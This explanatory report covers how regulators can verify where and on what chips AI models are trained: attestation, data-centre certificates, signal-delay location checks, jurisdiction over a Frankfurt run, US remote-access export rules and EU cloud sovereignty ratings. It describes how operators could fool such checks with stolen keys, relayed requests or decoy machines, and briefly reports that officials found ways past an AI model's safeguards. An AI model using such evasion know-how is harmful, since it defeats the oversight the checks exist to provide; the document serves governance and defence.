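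The European Commission proposed a revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act in January 2026. The revision would let the Commission designate countries that raise cybersecurity concerns, identify high-risk suppliers linked to them, and restrict those suppliers' components in important systems. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a separate proposal from June, presents the two as complementary. The revision would deal with supply-chain risks, and the new act with control over cloud services.

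Excluding a country's suppliers can reduce a buyer's exposure to a hostile government, but it does not show that the remaining suppliers' products are sound. A rule based on headquarters would miss foreign-owned factories in the excluded country, and one based on place of production would miss that country's firms abroad. To comply with a ban on particular chipmakers, a buyer needs a bill of materials that lists individual chips. A platform certificate may name the maker of a network card but not the maker of every chip on it.

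## How can a remote party check which hardware did the training, and where?

The checks in the previous section need someone who can start the server and look at the results. A regulator, customer or foreign government usually has only a network connection to a machine that somebody else operates and may want to misrepresent. Remote attestation lets them check what kind of processor and GPU the machine has and what software they loaded at startup. It doesn't reveal where the machine is, so evidence of location has to come from somewhere else, such as the data centre's owner or the time a signal takes to reach the chip.

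### How a server reports on itself

Intel's trusted execution environment for servers, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), protects a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on a physical one. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and blocks the host's software from accessing it. The GPU needs separate protection because it does most of the training computation. Nvidia's confidential-computing mode provides this, but only when used with a protected virtual machine on the main processor.

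Suppose a developer rents a server with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs, and a regulator abroad wants to check it. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes Intel's part of the check, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes Nvidia's.

1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its initial contents. As the operating system loads, hashes of the later components go into running values like those of measured boot.
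2. The regulator sends a new random number. The virtual machine asks the processor for a report that contains this number and the measurements.
3. A small Intel program on the same server, called the quoting enclave, checks the report and signs it.
4. The regulator checks the signature. Intel has certified a key that belongs to that particular processor, and this key vouches for the one that signed the report.
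5. The regulator compares the measurements with the values it expects for the agreed software.
6. A checking program inside the virtual machine sends another random number to the GPU, which returns its own signed report. The GPU derives its signing key from a secret that Nvidia burned into the chip, mixed with measurements of the firmware.
7. The program follows a chain of five certificates from that key to Nvidia's root certificate and asks an Nvidia service whether any of them has been revoked.
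8. The GPU's report holds 64 measurement records. The program compares them with reference values from Nvidia and reports a failure if any of them doesn't match.

The regulator can rely on the GPU check because Intel's measurements cover the program that carries it out.

To check a measurement, the regulator needs to know what hash to expect. If the developer publishes the virtual machine's source code, the regulator can build it independently and calculate that hash. If part of the software is secret, the regulator can't connect the hash it receives to any code it has read. Rezabek and colleagues note that Microsoft's Azure cloud used to have this problem because its confidential virtual machines relied on a closed layer of Microsoft's software.

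A correct measurement at launch also leaves out much of what happens later. Many data centres manage their jobs with a program called Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a session inside a running confidential virtual machine. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a component that hashes the training or inference program itself and sends a signed result to a checking service, which releases the keys for the data only if the program matches an agreed policy. Systems such as PAL\*M add the further measurements needed for attested claims about the datasets.

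Attestation is quick. On a server with an Nvidia H200 GPU, Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.16 seconds to attest the processor and GPU together. A real check would probably take longer, since they kept the verifier on the same machine and skipped some steps. They could not verify Intel's signature because their hardware was pre-production, and their checking software did not recognise all of the GPU's measurements.

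### Whom the verifier has to trust

A verifier who accepts these reports trusts Intel and Nvidia to have designed the hardware correctly, kept their signing keys safe and supplied accurate reference values. Both companies are American, so their signatures would do little to reassure a government that suspects the United States of interfering with chips.

Outsiders can check only part of Nvidia's design, because most of it is closed. Gu and colleagues studied it on an H100 GPU by intercepting traffic between the GPU and its drivers, and by reading every address in the block of control registers that the host can reach. With protection on, 99.78% of the addresses returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values, and Nvidia has not documented what most of these registers do.

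Gu and colleagues found a more specific weakness in the channel that carries management commands to the GPU. Nvidia encrypts the commands but leaves most of the accompanying labels and pointers readable. An attacker who controls the host could change the pointers so that commands arrive out of order, repeat or go missing. The researchers did not use this to falsify a training run, and they reported it to Nvidia. But this kind of flaw matters more to someone verifying a training run than to a customer who only wants privacy, because the verifier cares at least as much about whether the computation ran as described as about whether it stayed secret.

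### What the protection costs

Most published measurements of confidential computing on GPUs are for running finished models and are a poor guide to training. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured both running and training models on one server with eight B200 GPUs, with the protection on and off. A training step for a model with 41 billion weights took 15.8 seconds with protection on and 13.95 seconds with it off. The delay came from encrypting the results that the GPUs constantly exchange, while their arithmetic was as fast as without protection.

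| Work | Hardware | Cost of protection | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 8 B200 GPUs | 13% longer per step | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training, 41 billion weights, 8-bit numbers | 8 B200 GPUs | 24% longer per step | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training, about 43 billion weights, of which each token uses only some | 8 B200 GPUs | 11% longer per step | Asad and Grunseid |
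| Running models, well configured | 1 to 8 B200 GPUs | about 1–3% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| Running models, poorly configured | B200 GPUs | 30–40% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| Running a model with 8 billion weights | 1 H200 GPU | 35–63% less output | Schambach and colleagues |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor with an interest in reporting small slowdowns, but they also report and explain the bad results. For running models, most of the slowdown came from software that waited for each encrypted transfer before starting the next step, and changing the software removed nearly all of it. They found no similar fix for training, where they attribute the slowdown to hardware limits.

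Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across several servers, which is how developers train large models. The larger Apertus 1.5 model, for example, used 512 servers. Normally a network card can read a GPU's memory directly and send the contents to a GPU in another server. Confidential mode blocks this direct transfer, so the data has to pass through the main processor at both ends, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. The overhead for a large cluster could therefore be well above 13%, and a regulator should have it measured before requiring confidential mode for large runs. A new standard for connecting devices to protected virtual machines could make direct transfer possible in confidential mode, but the hardware and drivers they tested did not yet support it.

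But the technology is improving quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) still described confidential computing as limited to one GPU at a time. Two months later, Asad and Grunseid published results showing it working on eight.

### A valid report from the wrong place

Rezabek and colleagues point out that an attestation report shows what code is running but not where. Intel's signature on a report means that a genuine Intel processor produced it. The report would look the same whether that processor was in a guarded data centre or in the developer's basement.

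Location matters partly because it determines who can get physical access to the machine. Attackers with such access have extracted attestation keys from servers using equipment costing less than $1,000. According to Rezabek and colleagues, Intel and AMD both treat these attacks as out of scope, meaning their products are not designed to resist them. Nvidia takes a similar position on advanced physical attacks against its GPUs.

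A verifier who distrusts the operator can't rely on a valid report alone, because someone who has stolen a key can sign a report for an unprotected machine and fill in whatever measurements the verifier expects. Revoking the key helps only after someone notices the theft. A false report from the main processor also undermines the GPU's report, because the program that checks the GPU runs inside the virtual machine.

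The manufacturers' position may be acceptable to a customer who rents from a large cloud company and mainly fears hackers or other tenants. But a government checking a rival's data centre mainly suspects the operator, who has constant, unsupervised physical access to the hardware. That government would also need some control over physical access, for example through inspectors or sealed enclosures that record any attempt to open them.

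### Proof of Cloud

Rezabek and colleagues propose a partial solution, Data Center Execution Assurance, which produces a "Proof of Cloud". It adds the data centre's owner as a second root of trust, alongside the one Intel provides. The owner certifies the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) in each of its servers, and the verifier checks that the TPM and the protected virtual machine are in the same server.

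A simple version would require only that both reports be valid. A dishonest operator could defeat it by running the virtual machine on its own premises and forwarding the TPM requests to a rented server in a reputable data centre. Both reports would be genuine, but they would come from different machines.

To prevent this, the design links the two reports. The version for a developer that rents a whole server and installs its own host software works as follows:

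1. As the server starts, Intel's measured-launch feature records the host software in the physical TPM. This includes the program that provides a virtual TPM to the protected virtual machine.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while the host software matches the approved measurements. The physical TPM signs a statement vouching for this key.
3. The protected virtual machine puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key into its Intel-signed report.
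4. The verifier checks that both reports contain its random number, that the key matches the hash, that the two sets of measurements agree, and that the physical TPM's certificate comes from the data centre's owner.

If the operator forwarded the questions to a different server, that server's key would not match the hash in Intel's report. The owner's certificate identifies the particular machine, which measurements alone cannot do because two servers with identical software produce identical measurements.

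The design also has a version for ordinary cloud rentals, in which the cloud company manages the host software and the virtual TPM. This version is easier to deploy but gives weaker evidence, because the link between the reports depends on the company running its systems honestly.

Both versions assume that the owner doesn't attack its own servers physically, certifies only TPMs in its own data centres, and clears the keys from any server that leaves. They also assume nobody tampered with the server before it arrived. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation than it could gain by cheating. This argument is plausible when a large commercial provider rents servers to an unrelated developer, but much weaker when the developer owns the data centre, as many large AI companies do, or when a government controls the provider and wants to hide a training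 run.

The extra checks add little delay. Rezabek and colleagues put the total at about 0.6 seconds, with roughly 0.3 for the virtual TPM's report, 0.05 for Intel's report on Google's cloud and 0.2 for the comparison. Intel's report took about 1.1 seconds on their own server, which would bring the total to about 1.6. Either delay is negligible in a run that lasts weeks, even if the verifier repeats the check every hour.

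Availability is a bigger obstacle. Of the five cloud companies that Rezabek and colleagues compared, only Google offered the necessary Intel features for both versions. Their measurements cover the processor and TPM but not a GPU, so the design still needs testing on a training server. Intel has a simpler scheme in which an organisation signs a statement that it owns a particular processor. A verifier could use this to identify the hardware's owner, but not to check whether the host software is in an approved state.

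### Measuring distance by signal delay

A verifier can also estimate where a chip is without the data centre's help. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Since no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply means that the chip must be close:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the verifier sends a request, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the verifier. Part of the route could be by radio, which is faster than fibre, so a cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which raises the limit to 1,500 kilometres.

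Suppose an exporter sells a chip to a company in Singapore, and a landmark there gets a reply from it in 10 milliseconds. The chip could be in Singapore, Malaysia or parts of Indonesia, but it can't be in mainland China, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. That may be all an export regulator needs to know, but the reply time wouldn't be enough to show which of two neighbouring data centres did the training.

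Most errors make the chip look farther away than it is. Cables rarely follow a straight line, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign. Every extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the estimate. If the chip in Singapore took 25 milliseconds to reply, the limit would be 2,500 kilometres, and the measurement could no longer rule out southern China. The operator can add delay on purpose, but this only makes it harder to show that the chip is where it should be.

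*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the usual location estimate as very imprecise but notes that a landmark close to the chip could make it much more precise. If the reply arrives within half a millisecond, for instance, the chip must be within 50 kilometres of the landmark. Verifiers can also combine measurements from several landmarks, though irregular network routes make this difficult. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using past measurements from each landmark to work out which location best fits all the delays.

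Assuming ordinary internet speeds gives a narrower estimate of a chip's location than using the speed of light, but it is easier to fool. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that an operator could use private high-speed fibre to shorten the delay and make a chip appear to be somewhere else. A distance limit based on the speed of light would still hold. An attacker who takes over a landmark can defeat both methods by reporting false times.

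The cost is small compared with the revenue from AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Ansari estimates a total of under $1 million over several years. Both sources cite the same 2024 study by Brass and Aarne, so the cost is less certain than either estimate suggests.

### Making sure the right chip answers

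A delay check measures the distance to whatever holds the chip's key. An operator who extracts the key from a GPU can ship the GPU out of Singapore and leave a small decoy computer there to answer the landmark. The check therefore has the same weakness against physical attacks as attestation.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tried to identify GPUs without a key. Tiny manufacturing differences affect the order in which parts of a GPU reach a shared counter when they race to update it. Their program runs many such races, with timings that depend on a new number from the verifier each time, and uses the resulting order as a fingerprint.

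In a test of 24 H200 GPUs, fingerprinting identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, or every time when using the better of two attempts. But the sample was tiny, and it has not yet been shown that the fingerprints remain stable as a chip ages or its temperature changes.

The method also conflicts with the distance check, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. An operator who made the program run 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide about 2,900 kilometres of fibre. Tee and Happel recognise that an operator might speed up the program, and they call for adversarial testing. For now, the fingerprint is more promising as a way to identify a chip than as part of a timing check.

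### What chipmakers offer now

Avellar and Grunewald name only Nvidia as developing delay-based location checks, though they say AMD could do so too. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia's version was reportedly due first on its Blackwell chips. TechInformed, citing Reuters, described Nvidia's software as optional and said it estimates which country a chip is in, much as other internet services estimate a user's location.

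Nvidia has since released a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. Its announcement describes daily attestation of Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, and a display that groups machines by the location the customer gave when enrolling them. It does not mention measuring location by signal delay. A verifier shouldn't treat the customer's word as a check on location.

The service is also voluntary. When Nvidia first described it in December 2025, the company stressed that customers would choose whether to install it and that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology. A smuggler would not install it. Delay checks could work against smuggling only if someone required them and treated a missing response as a reason to investigate. A bill before the US Congress would require some form of location check on exported AI chips, but not necessarily this one. Even a compulsory delay check would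 cover only chips that are switched on and connected, so a chip could disappear between the factory and the data centre without missing a check.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend using delay checks for routine monitoring and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. Inspectors can be fooled too. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Supermicro over an alleged scheme to smuggle servers to China. According to the indictment, the real servers were already gone when inspectors arrived, and the inspectors were shown non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors check serial numbers first and then request a signed attestation from a powered-on chip, which a replica with no working chip could not produce.

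## Which governments can inspect, stop or restrict a training run?

A government can send inspectors, demand data or block a delivery only if its law covers someone or something involved in the run. Suppose a French firm trains a model in Frankfurt. It rents servers from the German subsidiary of a US cloud company, the servers contain Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, and contractors collected the training data in India. Power over this run can come from territory, the cloud provider's nationality, export rules on technology, or rules on the data.

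| Government | What it could obtain or see | What it could stop | Main laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Servers and stored data, as evidence of a crime | The run, if police seize the servers | Code of Criminal Procedure |
| France | The firm's records and premises, to check its use of personal data | Any use of personal data in the run | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that national authorities enforce |
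| European Union | Documents about a large general-purpose model, and access to test it | Release of the model in the EU | AI Act |
| United States | Data that the cloud company holds or controls | The cloud service, through sanctions, and future chip deliveries | CLOUD Act, International Emergency Economic Powers Act, Export Administration Regulations |
| Taiwan | Exporters' permit applications | Chip shipments leaving Taiwan | Foreign Trade Act |
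| India | Records held by the contractors | Future transfers of personal data | Digital Personal Data Protection Act |
| China | Nothing, unless the run has a Chinese owner, supplier or dataset | Data leaving China | Data Security Law, Personal Information Protection Law |

None of these governments requires a licence simply to train a model in Frankfurt. Their powers mostly depend on a suspected crime, misuse of personal data or a link to a restricted country.

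### Power over the place and the firm

German prosecutors have the most direct power because the machines are in Germany. With a judge's order, they can search the data centre and seize equipment or copies of data, but they would need to connect the search to a particular offence. Seizing the servers would end the run, though a copy of the data would often be enough for the investigation.

The French regulator, CNIL, would normally take the lead on personal data because the firm is headquartered in France. It can enter the firm's premises, demand information and ban the use of the data. The regulator in Hesse, the German state that includes Frankfurt, could act alone only in urgent cases and for up to three months. The GDPR also protects the people in India whose data the firm uses, because the firm is established in the EU. A dataset with no personal information, such as weather readings,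 would fall outside these powers.

Regulators have used data law to restrict training. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the High Court to stop X, the social network, from training its Grok model on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to suspend the use of posts collected between May and August, and later made the commitment permanent. The case covered only one source of data, so X could keep training on others.

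The EU's AI Act can also tell the European Commission about a run before it ends. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model, or of learning that it will. A common estimate of the total is

operations = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. At about six operations per weight per token, the first Apertus model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, took about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. Above it, the European Commission can ask for documents and test the model, but its strongest measure is to keep the model off the EU market. The Act doesn't let the Commission switch off the servers used for training, even if they are in an EU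 city such as Frankfurt.

### What a US parent company changes

The CLOUD Act of 2018 settled a dispute over whether Microsoft had to give US investigators emails it stored in Ireland. The Act requires a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are stored. To get the contents of a customer's files, investigators generally need a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause that the files contain evidence of a crime. The Act therefore gives US officials no general right to inspect foreign training runs. But a warrant could cover the French firm's datasets, checkpoints and logs, as long as the US parent controls the data its German subsidiary stores.

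In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it a year later.

Cloud companies cannot promise to refuse a valid order. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but that it had never happened. Amazon Web Services said in 2025 that, since it began counting in 2020, no request had led it to give the US government content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. These statements suggest that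 such disclosures are rare, but customers can do little to check, because a US court can forbid a provider from telling them about an order.

European law can conflict with such US orders. Under the GDPR, a foreign court's order is not by itself a valid reason to send personal data abroad. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also required cloud providers to guard non-personal data in the EU against foreign government access that would conflict with European law. A 1968 French "blocking statute" restricts sending commercial or technical documents abroad as evidence outside treaty channels. The CLOUD Act lets a provider challenge an order that conflicts with foreign law, but only if the foreign country has a special agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia had such agreements by 2025, but France and Germany did not. The provider in Frankfurt could still ask the US court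 to consider the conflict, but the result would be less certain.

Encryption protects the French firm better than a contract does. If the provider never has the keys, it can hand over only unreadable files. But training requires readable data inside the processor, so the firm would also need the confidential-computing mode described in the previous section, which would slow training.

The United States could stop the run by imposing sanctions on the French firm, which would generally forbid American companies to serve it. In February 2025 the US government sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, and the Associated Press later reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. It has since promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its European cloud services, but the courts could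 uphold such an order.

This dependence extends beyond one firm. In its proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act, the European Commission said that three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market. EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. The Commission named foreign demands for data and sudden loss of service as risks.

### Chips that stay under US export law

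The chips in Frankfurt were made in Taiwan, so Taiwan could have refused a permit to export them. It has used this kind of power against Chinese companies, adding Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers in June 2025. Taiwan has little control over the chips once they reach Germany.

Under the foreign direct product rule, US export law covers certain goods made abroad with American technology or software, including advanced AI chips. The law can apply again after the first sale, when someone resells the chips, moves them or changes their use. US officials can punish an operator that breaks the rules and cut off its future supply, but the export rules do not give them a way to turn off a chip.

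Until November 2026, these rules let a Chinese company that could not import a chip rent the same chip in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS decided that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014.

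A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows the gap. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), 2026) requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, "wherever located", that will provide significant computing power to certain companies. Those companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a group of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China. BIS decides applications case by case. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

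The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s. The first Apertus models were trained on up to 4,096 GPUs of similar speed, with a combined TPP of about 65 million, so a Chinese company could rent a cluster of that size only if its supplier obtained a licence.

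Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's briefing, explains how the rule deals with some obvious ways around it. Data centres networked to share work count as one. A data centre that starts serving a Chinese company after buying its chips needs a licence at that point, even if it did not originally import them. The rule still covers chips built into a foreign-made server. But a customer could still rent from several unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold at each.

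### What operators must find out

A data centre must check where each large customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, and whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls the customer. It must also work out how much computing power the customer can use across linked sites. Chip exporters and foreign chip factories have to investigate their customers too. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely, so an operator can't protect itself by not asking questions.

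Intermediaries make these checks harder. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. A data centre operator that recorded only Speedmatrix's name would not have known who was using the chips.

In the Frankfurt example, the provider would check the French firm's ownership and probably need no licence. If a Chinese company bought the firm halfway through the run, the provider would need a licence to continue above the threshold, even though the chips, data and code had not changed. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold when the rule started have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't get one risk losing future supplies.

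The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to other countries. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in those countries.

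### Expected effects in China

Evidence about the effects is early and comes mostly from unnamed sources. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Another developer, Z.AI, had hoped to finish training and release its GLM-5.5 model by the end of 2026, but one source said the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

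GLM-5.5 was already late before the rule took effect, and the same source partly blamed the delay on American companies' defences against distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers. The chip rule therefore can't explain the whole delay. Z.AI has also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and says its new design lets it match models about three to four times its size. If that is right, better designs could make up for some of the lost computing power.

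### Bills on chip location

The main US proposal for location checks is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. Members of both parties introduced a version in the House of Representatives. The original bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require that advanced chips have a way of verifying their location before they are exported. Companies would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved somewhere unauthorised or tampered with. The bill has not become law, and location checks by signal delay remain voluntary.

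If the bill passes, the chips in Frankfurt could regularly report their location to an American company or agency. These reports would not show which model the chips were training.

### Rules on moving the data

Data residency is the requirement or fact that data are stored and processed in a given place. The French firm's data do reside in Frankfurt, but that doesn't exempt them from the CLOUD Act.

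The GDPR restricts personal data leaving the EU, so bringing the dataset from India to Frankfurt is not a restricted transfer, but sending a copy back would be. The EU has not recognised India's data protection as equivalent to its own, so the firm would usually sign standard contract terms with the recipient and assess whether Indian law would undermine them. If engineers at the cloud company's US parent could open the dataset remotely, that would also count as a transfer.

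Transfers to the United States can use the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, a 2023 arrangement for American companies that certify their compliance. The EU's highest court struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of US surveillance. A lower EU court upheld the current one in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. A firm relying on it for a long project would be safer with another legal basis ready. The European Commission notes that the framework leaves concerns about dependence on foreign providers unresolved.

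India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets the government name countries to which companies may not send personal data. Under the timetable published in November 2025, that power takes effect in May 2027. The Act does not cover information that people have made public themselves, so it would not apply to some web pages. Some industries face stricter rules. Since 2018, for example, India's central bank has required payment companies to store payment data only in India. India could punish contractors who broke these rules, but it would need help from European authorities to recover a copy already in Frankfurt.

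China has no power over the example as it stands. Suppose the French firm added recordings of Chinese speakers from a supplier in Shanghai. Under rules from March 2024, the supplier's duties would depend mainly on how many people's information it had sent abroad since 1 January:

- Below 100,000 people, with no sensitive information, it could send the recordings without a special procedure.
- Between 100,000 and 1 million, it would need an official standard contract or a certificate.
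- Above 1 million, it would need to pass a security assessment by China's internet regulator.

The limit is much lower for sensitive information, such as voiceprints used to identify people. Sending such information abroad requires the security assessment if it covers more than 10,000 people, and generally requires the contract or certificate if it covers fewer. "Important data", whose misuse could harm national security or the economy, needs the assessment in any quantity. Chinese law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. An American provider with servers in China could therefore receive a US warrant that it cannot obey without breaking Chinese law.

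### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reports that the order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had released the models three days earlier and took them offline, probably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

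The reason for the restrictions is still disputed. Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic disagreed with the rationale and complained that it had received no specific details of the concern (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions, and access returned on 1 July. Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department had still not explained them.

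Foreign customers lost access to the models for 19 days because of an order addressed to their supplier. They had no part in the decision and no published reason to challenge. Hosting the models in a European data centre would not have helped, because the supplier itself had to comply. Customers who run a model from weights they have already downloaded are much less exposed to this kind of order.

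The order concerned access to finished models, so it is weak evidence about whether the United States would or could halt a training run abroad. It might still have disrupted the Frankfurt run. If the French firm had been using Fable 5 to write training examples or check code, it would have had to find a replacement or wait.

### The case for these powers and against them

BIS argues that rented chips can do the same harm as imported ones. It says advanced computing power could help hostile governments develop weapons, spy on computer networks and spread disinformation. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), presents the November rule as a way to stop companies from using foreign data centres to evade limits on shipping chips. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for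 AI.) The argument is strong if the original limits are justified, because banning a sale while allowing an equivalent rental makes little sense.

American prosecutors defend the CLOUD Act on the narrower ground that a suspect's files may be in any country where a cloud company has servers, and that a formal request to a foreign government can take many months. European regulators say their restrictions on data transfers protect people who never agreed to have their data sent abroad, where they may have fewer rights.

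Critics answer that broad powers make foreign customers distrust the suppliers subject to them. The European Commission's proposal treats dependence on such suppliers as a risk even when nobody has misused it. The rules also change often, so a customer planning a data centre that will operate for years can't assume that today's rules will last. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier in January to get approval to sell Nvidia H200s to China, ten months before the department restricted rentals.

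Companies also object that obeying a US warrant may mean breaking French or Chinese law. The November rule could cause disputes over earlier rentals to Chinese companies, which many operators had considered lawful. Morrison Foerster describes the government's claims about the legal status of those rentals as contestable.

Enforcement has been uneven. Since 2023, BIS has required licences for advanced chips sent to foreign offices of Chinese companies, but an announcement in May 2025 made it unclear whether it would enforce this. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that the requirement still applied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that nobody knew how many chips had been exported between the two announcements, and that data centres did not have to stop using them. The November rule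 could limit what Chinese companies do with some of those chips, but BIS first has to find out where they are and who is renting them.

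## How is sovereignty over computing measured, and what do the ratings show?

The French firm in the Frankfurt example could keep every file in Germany and still depend on an American company to finish its training run. It would have data residency but little sovereignty. Sovereignty is the ability of a state or organisation to decide what happens to a system without another state's permission or interference. The European Commission now rates cloud providers on sovereignty when it buys their services. The ratings show much about who owns and operates a cloud, but a provider can earn a high rating while using foreign chips, and the ratings don't show what data went into a model.

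### Why location is a weak test

Suppose two providers store a developer's data in Frankfurt. One is EU-owned, has all its administrators in the EU and leaves the encryption keys with the developer. The other has a foreign parent company whose engineers can open the files remotely, and its servers run software that the parent could stop updating. Both providers pass a data residency test, but a foreign government has far more influence over the second.

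In the Commission's rating, location is only one of several criteria within an objective that carries 10% of the score.

### How the Commission calculates a rating

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) began as part of a call for tenders to supply cloud services to EU institutions. It has eight objectives.

| Objective | Weight | Examples of what assessors consider |
|---|---|---|
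| Strategic | 15% | Who owns and finances the provider, and whether it could keep going without a vendor's support |
| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | Exposure to foreign laws such as the US CLOUD Act |
| Data and AI | 10% | Who holds the encryption keys, and where processing happens |
| Operational | 15% | Whether EU staff can run the service without a foreign vendor |
| Supply chain | 20% | Where companies make the hardware and write the software |
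| Technology | 15% | Open standards, open-source software and European processors |
| Security and compliance | 10% | Who watches for attacks and applies security patches |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% | Energy use, water use and reuse of equipment |

The European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026) gives 48 criteria, while its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, from the same month, counts 43 questions in the version for the tender. Nine of the 43 concern only the companies that deliver the service. Assessors ask another 19 separately about each technical layer, such as computing, storage and networking, so that they don't miss foreign software when the contractor is European.

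Each answer earns points and a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level, or SEAL:

- **SEAL-0:** Parties outside the EU have exclusive control, under foreign law.
- **SEAL-1:** EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce, and outside parties keep exclusive control.
- **SEAL-2:** EU law applies, but outside parties have indirect control and important dependencies remain.
- **SEAL-3:** EU law applies, and outside parties have only marginal control.
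- **SEAL-4:** The EU has complete control, with no critical dependencies outside it.

A provider's overall level is the lowest it reaches in any objective. One with SEAL-3 in seven objectives and SEAL-2 in the eighth is therefore SEAL-2 overall, and the headline level doesn't show which objective held it back. The buyer sets a minimum level and rejects any offer below it. It then compares the remaining offers partly by their sovereignty score:

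score = sum over the eight objectives of (points earned ÷ maximum points) × weight

Suppose a provider earns 40% of the points for supply chain, 50% for legal matters and 80% for everything else. Its score is 8 + 5 + 56 = 69%. Raising the supply-chain result to 80% would add 8 percentage points to the score, but raising the legal result to 80% would add only 3.

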